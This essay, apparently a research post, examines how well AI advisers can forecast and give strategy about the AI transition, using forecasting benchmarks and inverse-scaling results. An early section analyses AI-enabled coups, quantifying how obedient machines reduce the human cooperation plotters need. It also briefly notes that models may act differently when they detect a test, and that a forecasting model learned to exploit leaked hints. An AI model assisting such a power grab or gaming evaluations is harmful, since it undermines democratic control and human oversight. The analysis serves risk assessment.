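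A perfect checker also lets a model that is usually wrong find a right answer. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is right. After 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%, and the checker will find it. Now suppose the attempts are plans for preventing a coup, which no program can check. One in a thousand is still good, but a human judge accepts every good plan and 1% of the bad ones. Out of 100,000 plans, the judge would accept 100 good ones and 999 bad ones, so only about 9% of the accepted plans would be good. Generating more plans would not raise that percentage.

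Csaszar accepts much of this. He thinks AI can do strategy if people make strategy verifiable, and he proposes doing so with prediction tasks that have known outcomes, expert ratings of AI plans against human ones, and tests of abilities such as causal reasoning. He points to early evidence that experienced investors rated business plans written by a language model above those that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading startup accelerator. Investors can judge such plans because they have seen many companies succeed and fail, but no one has comparable experience of AI-enabled coups.

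### A coup that needs fewer people

The general's adviser could start from the historical record. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 coup attempts, of which 227, just under half, succeeded. They defined a coup attempt as an open, illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the head of government, and called it successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days.

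This figure already depends on human cooperation, because the record leaves out plots that fell apart before anyone acted, often because someone talked. If each person the plotters approach has a 5% chance of informing on them, a plot that needs 40 people stays secret with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. One that needs four people stays secret 81% of the time. Replacing most of the recruits with machines could therefore make coup attempts much more likely, even if the chance of success once a coup was under way stayed at one half.

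That chance would probably also change. In *Seizing Power*, Singh (2014) argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side and avoid fighting each other, so each tries to guess what the rest will do. This is why plotters rush to seize the broadcasting station and announce that they have already won. The actions of machines that obey one commander, like those Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, don't depend on such guesses.

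Let c be the chance that enough of the army joins the plotters or stands aside. Let s₁ be the chance of success if it does, and s₀ the chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of success is then

c × s₁ + (1 − c) × s₀.

With invented values of 0.55 for c, 0.9 for s₁ and 0.01 for s₀, the overall chance is about 50%, close to the historical rate. If the plotters control machines that can defeat the rest of the army, s₀ might rise to 0.9, which would raise the overall chance to 90% even though the soldiers are as loyal as before. If the government has equally strong machines that refuse unlawful orders, s₁ could fall to 0.1 and, with s₀ at 0.01, the overall chance would be below 6%. The historical record supports neither figure, because it contains no case in which either side had such machines.

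The adviser can still use the record of past coups if it knows why each pattern held. Advice that relies on soldiers hesitating, such as rotating commanders so that they don't build up a personal following, loses value as machines replace soldiers. Keeping any one person from commanding everything may still be useful, but the rule now has to cover whoever can update the software. The change will also be gradual. While people still supply the machines' fuel, repairs and spare parts, a strike could hinder a coup, so an adviser would have to ask how long the plotters' machines could run without those workers.

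### What past growth can say about an intelligence explosion

The minister's question looks easier, because there is plenty of data on technological progress and more arrives every month. METR, an organization that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If the trend continued, models would reach a working month of about 167 hours after another 2.6 doublings, or a little over nine months.

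That forecast is useful to the minister, but it covers tasks, not the speed of research. Google DeepMind's evidence on research speed is mixed. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview published on November 29, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements may refer to different periods or different kinds of gain. The size of the speed-up seems hard to determine even inside a leading laboratory.

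A small speed-up today would also be poor evidence of a small one later. Suppose AI does 80% of the work of research ten times as fast as people do, while people do the other 20% at their usual speed. The work then takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the time it used to, a speed-up of about 3.6. If the AI becomes a hundred times as fast as people, the speed-up rises only to 4.8, and it can never exceed 5 while people still do their 20%. If AI then takes over that 20% as well, the speed-up jumps to 100. Every measurement so far comes from a period when people still did part of the work, so a smooth trend in the data would look the same whether or not a jump lay ahead. Once people no longer limit progress, something else might, such as the computing power needed for experiments.

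The longer history of technology can help with a different part of the question, how fast research gets harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with results. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, roughly 21 times in all. The research effort behind it grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of the transistor count.

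This ratio matters because AI that did all the research would supply the research effort itself. If each doubling of AI capability doubles that effort, progress speeds up when each doubling of effort can sustain more than one further doubling of capability, and slows down when it sustains less than one. The chip record gives a ratio of about five, which would imply an explosion. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the productivity of the whole US economy imply a ratio of about a third, and no explosion. The minister's adviser would have to say which of these AI research resembles more, and why. AI research might also differ from both, or its ratio might fall as the easier improvements run out.

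So the data can narrow the question a good deal by showing how quickly the human share of research is shrinking and how much each increase in research effort has achieved. The minister could require laboratories to report both. But an intelligence explosion would begin after people drop out of the research, and the data can't show what happens then.

### Human advisers had no precedent either

Lakhani argues that an AI adviser should be compared with a human expert, who also makes mistakes. In one study he cites, experienced dentists missed about 49% of cavities. When a question has no precedent, human experts have no more outcomes to learn from than the model does. In the early 1960s Alain Enthoven, a young civilian analyst at the Pentagon, reportedly said "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have" to end an argument with an Air Force general.

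Nuclear strategy is perhaps the best example of people giving advice without precedent. American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, but no one had seen a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), Bernard Brodie, a historian of naval strategy, argued that the main purpose of armed forces must now be to avert wars rather than win them. He started from the familiar fact that people avoid attacks in which they will lose more than they gain, and asked what would follow from a weapon that one side could not reliably stop. His conclusion that a country would not gain from attacking if its victim could still strike back became the foundation of deterrence.

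Others drew very different conclusions from similar facts. The novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told American scientists in 1960 that if the arms race continued, some of the bombs would go off within ten years, and he called this a certainty. The arms race continued, and no one used a nuclear weapon in those ten years. Some prominent thinkers, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favored attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up its arsenal.

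The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weak evidence that Brodie was right. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would have been about 45%. If it had been 0.1% a year, the chance would have been about 92%. Eighty years without a nuclear war therefore only about doubles the odds of the lower risk relative to the higher one. Nuclear strategy was the most closely studied strategic problem of the twentieth century, yet no one can say with confidence how much of the outcome was due to good advice and how much to luck.

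Models have been trained on these strategists' work but may not apply its lessons. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) gave scenarios to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and had them react to one another's moves. Even models aware of the risk of escalation could be drawn into exchanges that spiraled toward conflict, as human leaders have been. Mazarr calls the evidence anecdotal because it comes from a small number of scenarios.

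The most reliable early nuclear advice concerned parts of the problem that people could check without fighting a nuclear war, such as how far a bomber could fly or how much warning a base would get. In the early 1950s Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues at RAND, a research organization that advised the Air Force, studied where to base American bombers, many of which were to operate from overseas bases close to the Soviet Union. They calculated flying distances, warning times and bomb damage, and found that a surprise attack could destroy much of the force on the ground. They recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the overseas bases mainly for refueling.

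An AI adviser could divide the general's problem in the same way. No one has the experience to say whether a new kind of coup would succeed, but the army can find out whether one supplier's machines would act against another's. It could hold an exercise in which part of the force receives unlawful orders, and count how many machines obey and how many of the others move to stop them. The machines might behave differently if they could tell it was an exercise, so the general would have to make the orders look real.

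## How well do models forecast events they have not seen?

Forecasting is the closest thing there is to a scored test of strategic advice, most of which contains forecasts. An adviser that tells a minister to slow down the national AI project is predicting, among other things, that rivals won't use the pause to overtake it. People rarely learn whether advice was good, because they never see what would have happened otherwise. A dated forecast is easier to judge, and if the event falls after the model's knowledge cutoff, the outcome can't have been in its training data.

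The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (f − o)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating confidence worsens the average score. If events of some kind happen 80% of the time, a forecaster who says 80% each time will average 0.16, while one who says 100% will average 0.20.

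### Level with the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, an ongoing competition, compares AI systems with superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. Half of its questions are dataset questions, which software generates from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, which come from websites where people bet on events or estimate their chances, for example whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

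By July 2026 several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. Its p-value was 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction 41% of the time. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and Google DeepMind's had 0.14. None of these is low enough to show a difference in accuracy, but there may still be one.

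AI systems had caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July, 17 entries were ahead of them in the early results. These questions suit software because they mostly require looking up figures and calculating base rates. The institute considers market questions a better test in some ways because they often call for judgment about one-off events. Cassi ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions too, which no AI system had done before.

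*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that the human forecasts in this comparison came from 39 superforecasters who made them once, in July 2024. The AI entries have answered different questions since, so the institute has to adjust statistically for question difficulty. It acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of their usual method. The objection is fair, but Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' services.

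Tournaments run by the forecasting website Metaculus largely meet it. Each season, ten professional forecasters, who can discuss the questions with one another, compete against a team of the ten best bots, which can't see the professionals' forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability they gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, which means they typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the professionals did. They averaged −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Good Judgment had cited these tournaments as ones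 the professionals kept winning by a large margin, which was true until 2025.

### Forecasting without a market price

Good Judgment also questions what market questions measure. On a betting site, a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens might cost 36 cents, which implies a probability of about 36%. ForecastBench gives participants the price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

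Dominus compared 527 entries with a baseline that submits the market price unchanged. 442 entries did significantly worse than the baseline, and none did demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each appears to beat the baseline when tested alone. The table shows scores from August 2026 on ForecastBench's scale, where 100 is perfect foresight.

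| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (July 2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The superforecasters also saw the prices, so Cassi's access to them doesn't make the comparison unfair. Dominus also cautions that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove that a model copied it. But most of Cassi's improvement over guessing comes from information that other people had already put into the price.

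The general has no market price to draw on, because no well-informed market exists on whether a new kind of coup would succeed. Without a market price, the baseline models did barely better than chance. They also lacked the tools that competition entries can use, so their score probably understates what a good system could do. The Metaculus results suggest the same, although bots that search the web can often find market prices there.

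Good Judgment reports that the Financial Times tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onward and found that it matched the market. The system's explanation of one forecast included the words "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment adds that superforecasters beat both the system and the market before the September 2025 meeting, when they kept their forecast of a rate cut at 100% while the market's was in the low 90s. The difference in Brier score on that one question was less than 0.01.

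An adviser with no price to consult can still read the news, but Karkar and Chopra (2026) found in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* that news can make forecasts worse. They gave four models 150 questions, 25 in each of six fields, with and without ten news snippets. In finance, news raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 40% to 68%. In technology, it lowered Claude 3.7's from 68% to 52%, a difference of four questions. One model was 85% confident that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. After reading headlines that called such a rise likely, it wrongly switched its forecast to yes. These models are old and the samples small, but the mistake is still a concern, because if the general's adviser searches for news about AI-enabled coups, nearly everything it finds will be about what might happen.

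### New discoveries and new products

Scientific discoveries resemble the minister's question more closely, because they seldom have a market price and their details have no exact precedent. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions about whether something would be achieved, by what method and when. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the right method from a list of four 79% of the time. When asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49% of the time, while always answering no would have been right 57% of the time.

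The poor yes-or-no result may be due more to the fine detail in the questions than to their being about the future. Many of the questions describe a real finding with some detail altered, and GPT-5.4 did barely better (50%) on findings from before its cutoff, which its training text might have contained.

GPT-5.4 also expected advances an average of 9.5 months later than they came. Part of this error probably comes from how Wu and colleagues chose their questions, because they included only advances published by March 2026. Even a forecaster with sound expectations about science as a whole, including advances that still haven't come, would on average predict dates that are too late for this sample.

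To find out why the models did badly, Wu and colleagues varied which documents the models could search. They scored predicted dates from 0 to 1, with 1 for the exact month. For events after its cutoff, GPT-5.4's score rose by 0.07 when it could search documents from before the cutoff, a gain they call the knowledge gap. It rose by a further 0.44, which they call the forecasting gap, when it could search everything, including reports of the event itself. So more background reading would have helped only a little. But even a perfect forecaster would score higher after reading the answer, so the forecasting gap reflects unavoidable uncertainty as well as poor use of the evidence.

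In a comparison covering 100 advances in AI, people answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, while GPT-4o, given the same documents, answered 52.5% correctly. This suggests that the evidence allowed better forecasts than GPT-4o made. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and many of the events had already happened when the people answered. They were told to skip any events they recognized, but some may have partly remembered the results.

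Models did much better in a contest to predict which new products would attract money. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) studied 30 technology projects that were raising funds on Kickstarter in autumn 2025. They gave models and people the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, and put the predictions in a public archive before anyone knew the outcomes. Each of the 19 models compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons per model.

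The ranking by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual order of funds raised, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give. It put about 79% of pairs of projects in the right order. Three investors with business-school training had correlations between 0.04 and 0.45, and a ranking pooled from 346 managers had 0.19. With only 30 projects, Gemini's lead over the best investor could be luck (p = 0.063), and picking the best of 19 models tends to overstate its skill somewhat. But most of the GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so the result doesn't depend on one model.

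This supports Csaszar's view that AI can do strategy when people can verify the results, but the case was a favorable one for AI. The projects were probably new combinations of familiar parts. Thousands of earlier campaigns and product launches have left a record of what people will pay for, and nothing suggests that what makes a pitch raise money changed in late 2025.

### Training on forecasts

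Forecasting can supply some of the feedback that training in high-level strategy lacks. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used software to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 short-answer questions like "Who will be Ukraine's next prime minister?" They then trained a small model to answer and to estimate the probability q that its answer was right.

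The reward combined accuracy with an adapted Brier score. If q is the probability the model gave its answer, the Brier part added 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and subtracted q² for a wrong one, so confident mistakes were penalized most. Rewarding accuracy alone made the model's probabilities less reliable, while using only the Brier-style reward made it explore too little on hard questions. Some of the generated questions also contained hints that revealed the answer. When Chandak and colleagues left those hints in, training made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for hints.

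The finished model forecast events from May to August 2025 as well as much larger commercial models did. Its accuracy and calibration improved, and its long-term predictions became more consistent with one another. The better calibration also carried over to tests unrelated to forecasting.

A well-calibrated adviser would be very useful to the minister, but its calibration may not extend to questions about the transition. In the study by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.4's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average when it chose among methods, but every model's confidence was off by between 16 and 31 points when it predicted whether advances would happen. Chandak and colleagues' method also can only produce practice questions about events that newspapers have already reported, so it can't produce one about how an intelligence explosion ends.

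### Out-of-date knowledge of AI

A forecast about AI has to start from what AI can do now, but a model's training text describes older systems. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, AI's time horizon (the length of task it can complete) grows by a factor of 2^(9/3.6), or about 5.7, in nine months. If a model nine months past its cutoff treats the systems in its training text as current, its forecast starts from a time horizon about 5.7 times too short, such as five hours when the true figure is 28. After 18 months the factor is 32. The true error may be larger, because people keep writing about a system long after its release, so the training text will contain little about the newest systems before the cutoff.

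A model that searches can correct its starting point, but it also needs the right rate of growth. Suppose the minister asks about AI a year from now, which is 21 months after the model's cutoff. Even with the correct date, a model that uses a doubling time of seven months will multiply the horizon in its training text by 8, whereas a doubling time of 3.6 months would multiply it by 57.

Only a few studies have directly measured how models forecast AI progress, and their results mostly agree. Wu and colleagues found that models predicted the timing of advances in AI more accurately than in the other sciences, but still predicted them too late. In one example, they told models that the record on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6% in April 2026, and asked when it would reach 83%. It did so the following month, and every model predicted a later date. Outdated knowledge can't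 fully explain this error, because the question gave the current score.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November, which gave the forecast a Brier score of 0.95², or about 0.90. Events that a good forecaster rates at 5% do sometimes happen, so this miss alone would be weak evidence of poor forecasting.

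But human forecasters have underestimated AI progress too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts underestimated it less. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It had already reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054.

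These misses are partly due to the same cause, faster progress after 2024, so they are not fully independent. Forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output. Still, if a model repeats the average published forecast of AI capabilities, its dates will probably be too late, and more so if progress keeps accelerating. Making every date earlier would be no better reasoned, and the dates would be too early if progress slowed.

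### From forecasts to advice

The minister needs a conditional forecast of what would happen if the project slowed down. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional forecasts about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought models had probably improved since, but were still worse than superforecasters. They expected better measurements within months.

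Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose armies that fear a coup tend to buy AI systems from several suppliers. A coup may then be more likely in armies with several suppliers, even if having several makes each army safer. The general needs a causal forecast of how the risk would change if the army bought from more suppliers and everything else stayed the same. No one can observe that in the real world, so the institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilizations, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again many times. This should show how much less accurate models are at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones. It won't show how well they forecast when the rules themselves change, because Freeciv's rules stay the same throughout a game.

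Nearly all the good results so far come from questions that resolve within weeks or months and resemble past events, such as earlier elections, rate decisions and product launches. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander tried a question without close precedents. He asked two commercial AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree on a treaty to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centers. One estimated 1% and the other 2.2%. People in his movement had put much of their money and effort into such a treaty, and he concluded that the question was outside what these systems are probably good at. He may be right, but he admits that it looks bad to reject the forecasters the first time their forecasts conflict with his worldview. Their scores can't settle the matter, because it would take hundreds of comparable treaty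 attempts to show even whether 1% or 2.2% was the better estimate, and there have been none.

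## What goes wrong when growth is explosive and may break?

The minister will often ask how much rather than whether, for example how capable the best AI will be in three years. If AI speeds up its own research, its capability may grow by more each year than it did the year before. That growth may also break if chips run short, a war interrupts their supply, or governments agree to pause.

In May 2026 three researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute reported that more capable models made worse long-range forecasts of quantities whose explosive growth may break. Researchers call this inverse scaling, because models usually get better at a task as they become larger and more capable.

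### Scoring a range of outcomes

The three researchers asked models for quantile forecasts, which give several points in the range of possible outcomes instead of a single number. The models gave their 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. A forecaster's 90th percentile, for example, is the number they think the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below.

Pinball loss scores one of these numbers. Let τ be the quantile level (0.9 for the 90th percentile), q the forecast and y the outcome. The loss is

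τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above the forecast, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below.

A forecast of the 90th percentile receives a penalty of 0.9 for each unit the outcome is above it and 0.1 for each unit the outcome is below it. With these weights, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by giving the number they believe has a 10% chance of being exceeded.

Suppose a quantity stands at 100 and is growing fast. A cautious forecaster sets the 90th percentile at 1,000 and a bold one sets it at 10,000.

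| Outcome | Loss of the cautious forecaster | Loss of the bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (growth breaks) | 80 | 980 |
| 9,000 (growth continues) | 7,200 | 100 |

The bold forecaster does worse than the cautious one if growth breaks and better if it continues. If these are the only two outcomes and growth breaks with probability r, the cautious forecaster's expected loss is 80r + 7,200(1 − r), and the bold one's is 980r + 100(1 − r). The two are equal when r is 0.8875, so the bold number is the better 90th percentile unless growth is at least 89% likely to break. It will still score badly on a collection of cases in which growth nearly always broke.

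The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, scores the whole forecast. It is twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels, and the researchers estimated that average from the five levels they had. Lower scores are better, and the score is in the same units as the quantity being forecast, such as cases of a disease. If a forecaster gives one number with complete certainty, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome, so it has no upper limit.

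### A game in which treasuries collapse

The first test used Freeciv, a game about building civilizations. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the set-up. Software plays several civilizations against one another for 60 turns. A model then reads a long report on the civilizations' money, cities, territory and technology, and forecasts these quantities at seven dates between 30 and 210 turns later. The answers come from continuing the game, so they can't have been in any model's training text. Models answered simple questions about the report almost perfectly, so misreading doesn't explain their forecasting errors.

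In 91% of cases, a civilization's treasury in this game fell more than 40% from its peak. Population, territory and the number of cities each declined in 35% to 48% of cases. The number of technologies can't fall, and the overall score is protected from long declines.

The researchers ranked 28 models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many public benchmarks into one scale, and compared this with their ranking by CRPS. A negative correlation means that more capable models tended to forecast worse. For forecasts 210 turns ahead, the correlation over all six quantities was −0.42. It was −0.46 for treasuries, −0.36 for territory, −0.12 for population and −0.10 for cities, but +0.22 for technologies and +0.12 for the overall score.

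Of these six, only the treasury result was statistically significant. Without treasuries, the correlation weakened to −0.26, which could be due to chance (p = 0.18). But the correlation over all six quantities strengthened to −0.68 when the researchers included only one model from each of 16 product lines, so the pattern didn't come from one company's models happening to be both capable and bad at the game.

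The more capable models had raised their upper percentiles. In one respect this was an improvement, because upper percentiles were generally too low. Across all models, only 61% of outcomes for the four quantities that can decline fell below the 90th percentile, when 90% should have. But a very high upper percentile scores badly when growth breaks, as it often did in this game. Lee and colleagues add that at the longest horizons, about half of treasury outcomes fell below a model's 10th percentile, when only 10% should have.

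### Epidemics and straight lines

A strategy game is too complex to show what causes the errors, so the researchers also simulated 50 epidemics in populations of 100,000 to a million. The number of new infections each day was β × S × I / N, where S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, I the number infected, N the population and β how easily the disease spreads. At first nearly everyone can catch it, so infections grow exponentially, but growth slows as S falls. An intervention also cut β by 30% to 70% at some point between day 70 and day 149. The researchers gave models 60 days of rising, unlabeled numbers and had them forecast up to 210 days ahead.

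As a control, the researchers made series that rose in a straight line and then dropped. The correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62 for the epidemic series and +0.61 for the linear ones, or −0.57 and +0.59 without one small model that the researchers added later. When the linear series dropped permanently instead of recovering, the correlation was +0.70. A sudden drop therefore doesn't cause inverse scaling by itself. Inverse scaling seems to require accelerating growth before the drop. The researchers didn't test accelerating growth that never breaks, where a bold forecaster would do well.

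The errors can become enormous because exponential growth produces enormous numbers. Infections that rise by 20% a day multiply by about 240 in 30 days and, if nothing stopped them, would multiply by more than 40 million billion in 210 days. None of the simulated populations had more than a million people, but a model given only a list of numbers doesn't have that information.

More capable models are usually larger and have had more post-training. To separate the effects of size and post-training, the researchers used Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Each size has a base version, which only predicts text, and a post-trained version. All four models continued the same 100 epidemics and 100 straight lines, ten times each. The table shows the median CRPS at 210 days.

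| Model | Epidemics | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, base | 190 | 5.3 |
| 70 billion, post-trained | 230 | 6.4 |
| 405 billion, base | 680 | 5.4 |
| 405 billion, post-trained | 23,000 | 5.4 |

Greater model size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the combination was worst. In the smaller model, post-training hardly changed the typical forecast but made 41% of the forecasts at least ten times worse. In the larger model, that share was 63%. Post-training didn't make any of the straight-line forecasts, or any of the epidemic forecasts 16 days ahead, that much worse. Meta's post-training includes instruction-following practice and safety training, among other things, and the experiment can't show which of them makes the forecasts worse.

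### Outbreaks, house prices and hyperinflation

The researchers then looked for the pattern in real data and found it in COVID-19 cases from 60 countries (a correlation of −0.49), house prices in 19 metropolitan areas, 12 hyperinflations and measles in American states before the vaccine. They chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because growth in them had reversed. This was a sensible way to test whether the effect exists outside simulations, but it can't show how often a model would fail like this in practice. The housing and hyperinflation samples are also too small for a precise estimate.

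The measles data are better evidence. They cover 1,339 outbreaks over 35 seasons, from 1928 to 1962, and the researchers didn't select them for how sharply they reversed. The correlation at 20 weeks was −0.41. Leaving out three models from the French company Mistral roughly halved it, to a level that chance could explain. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a November follow-up that extends the benchmark to two more simulators, adds that the data include only fairly large outbreaks. It also notes that the researchers used data from the complete season to choose a starting point before the peak for each forecast. Every outbreak in the sample was therefore going to turn.

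The follow-up also shows that the models' usual mistake on measles was to forecast too few cases. At 20 weeks, 82% of outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile, when at most 25% should have. The more capable models' poor scores probably came from a minority of forecasts that were far too high. Five models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, while some of the best averaged about 400.

A model might do better if told what the numbers measure. Naming the subject reversed the pattern for COVID-19 and weakened it for measles, but didn't change it for hyperinflation. Yet when four models were asked what was happening at the time in each of the 12 economies with hyperinflation, 46 of their 48 answers identified the crisis.

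In one forecast of Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform), adding downside uncertainty", and continued, "But following the trend". Its median forecasts were about seven million times too high, apparently because the possibility of a reversal barely affected its numbers.

Extended reasoning didn't help much either. When the researchers reran three leading models with it on some of the measles data, the models' long-range scores hardly changed.

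### What a yes-or-no score hides

Most tests of AI forecasting, including ForecastBench, use yes-or-no questions and the Brier score or something similar, so they would have missed this problem. Suppose the cautious and bold forecasters from the first example both give a 20% chance that the quantity will exceed 500. If the outcome is 200, both get a Brier score of 0.2², or 0.04, although their 90th percentiles are 1,000 and 10,000. A 90th percentile of ten million would give the same score.

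To see whether this happened in practice, the researchers converted the models' percentiles for the four reversible quantities in Freeciv into yes-or-no forecasts of whether each quantity would exceed its median across the games. More capable models did better by Brier score, with a correlation of +0.50, but worse when the same forecasts were scored by CRPS, with a correlation of −0.51. On the measles data, more capable models did better at all nine thresholds the researchers tried. Those thresholds all lay within the range of real outcomes, so they didn't test the values far above it, where the worst forecasts went wrong.

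Which score matters depends on the decision. If the minister will slow the project once AI passes a certain level, the minister needs a yes-or-no forecast, and these results favor the more capable adviser. If the minister must decide how many power stations to build, the size of the error matters, and the more capable adviser may be worse.

### Newer models and better-explained questions

Inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse on a task, sometimes disappears as models improve. The Inverse Scaling Prize contest had identified eleven such tasks. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that performance on many of them recovered in even larger models.

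The November follow-up suggests that something similar may have happened here. Lee and colleagues tested 24 models, many of them newer, and scored each forecast against 1,000 replays of the same game. More capable models now forecast quantities in Freeciv better, with a correlation of +0.59, and the correlation was positive at every horizon. The longest horizon was 150 turns, by which point the correlation in May was already −0.36. In a simulated epidemic, the November correlation was +0.75.

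But the questions had changed as well as the models. None of the questions about quantities in the game concerned treasuries, and four-fifths counted things like technologies and captured cities, which can only accumulate. The epidemic report described the disease, so a model could work out when the disease would run out of people to infect. Even so, only 7 of the 24 models beat a forecast that applied standard epidemic equations to the same report. These results fit the idea that models cope with explosive growth when they know what will end it, but no one has tested this directly by varying only whether they know.

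There is little evidence that people would do better. In a small pilot for the June paper, ten people answered 24 questions about the game. Their combined forecasts scored about the same as an even spread of probability over the possible answers.

### An explosion with no known rate of reversal

No one has tested a model on an intelligence explosion, so applying these results to one is inference. The cases are similar in that AI progress might also accelerate and then hit a limit. An adviser might therefore repeat the Brazilian mistake by discussing a chip shortage in its text but ignoring it in its figures. The minister could check for this without knowing the future. If the adviser gives a 30% chance that progress will stall at or below some level, its 25th percentile should not be above that level.

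It is much harder to say whether the adviser's upper estimates are too high. Every measles outbreak in the sample ended, and most Freeciv treasuries collapsed, so a forecaster could learn from other cases how often growth breaks. In the November study, a simple forecast that added the average change in other games to the current value had about a sixth of the best model's excess error. The minister can't use this method because there are no other intelligence explosions to average. In the two-outcome example, a 90th percentile of 10,000 was reasonable unless growth was almost certain to break, and no one knows how likely AI growth is to break.

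Models have also mostly predicted AI advances too late so far. A minister who lowered an adviser's figures because models overshoot epidemics could make a forecast that was already too low even worse.

Pinball loss also doesn't measure how much a mistake would harm the country, because its weights depend only on which percentile the forecaster is giving. If being unprepared for very fast progress would be a disaster, and preparing for it unnecessarily would only waste money, the minister may have good reason to plan for the upper estimate even while thinking it unlikely.

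The adviser could make this easier by giving a separate range and probability for continued growth and for each way growth might break. The adviser could base the ranges on evidence about chips, electricity and research, but the probabilities would be mostly judgment. The minister could vary the probabilities to see whether the decision changes.

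## What do models say about AI risk, and whose opinion is it?

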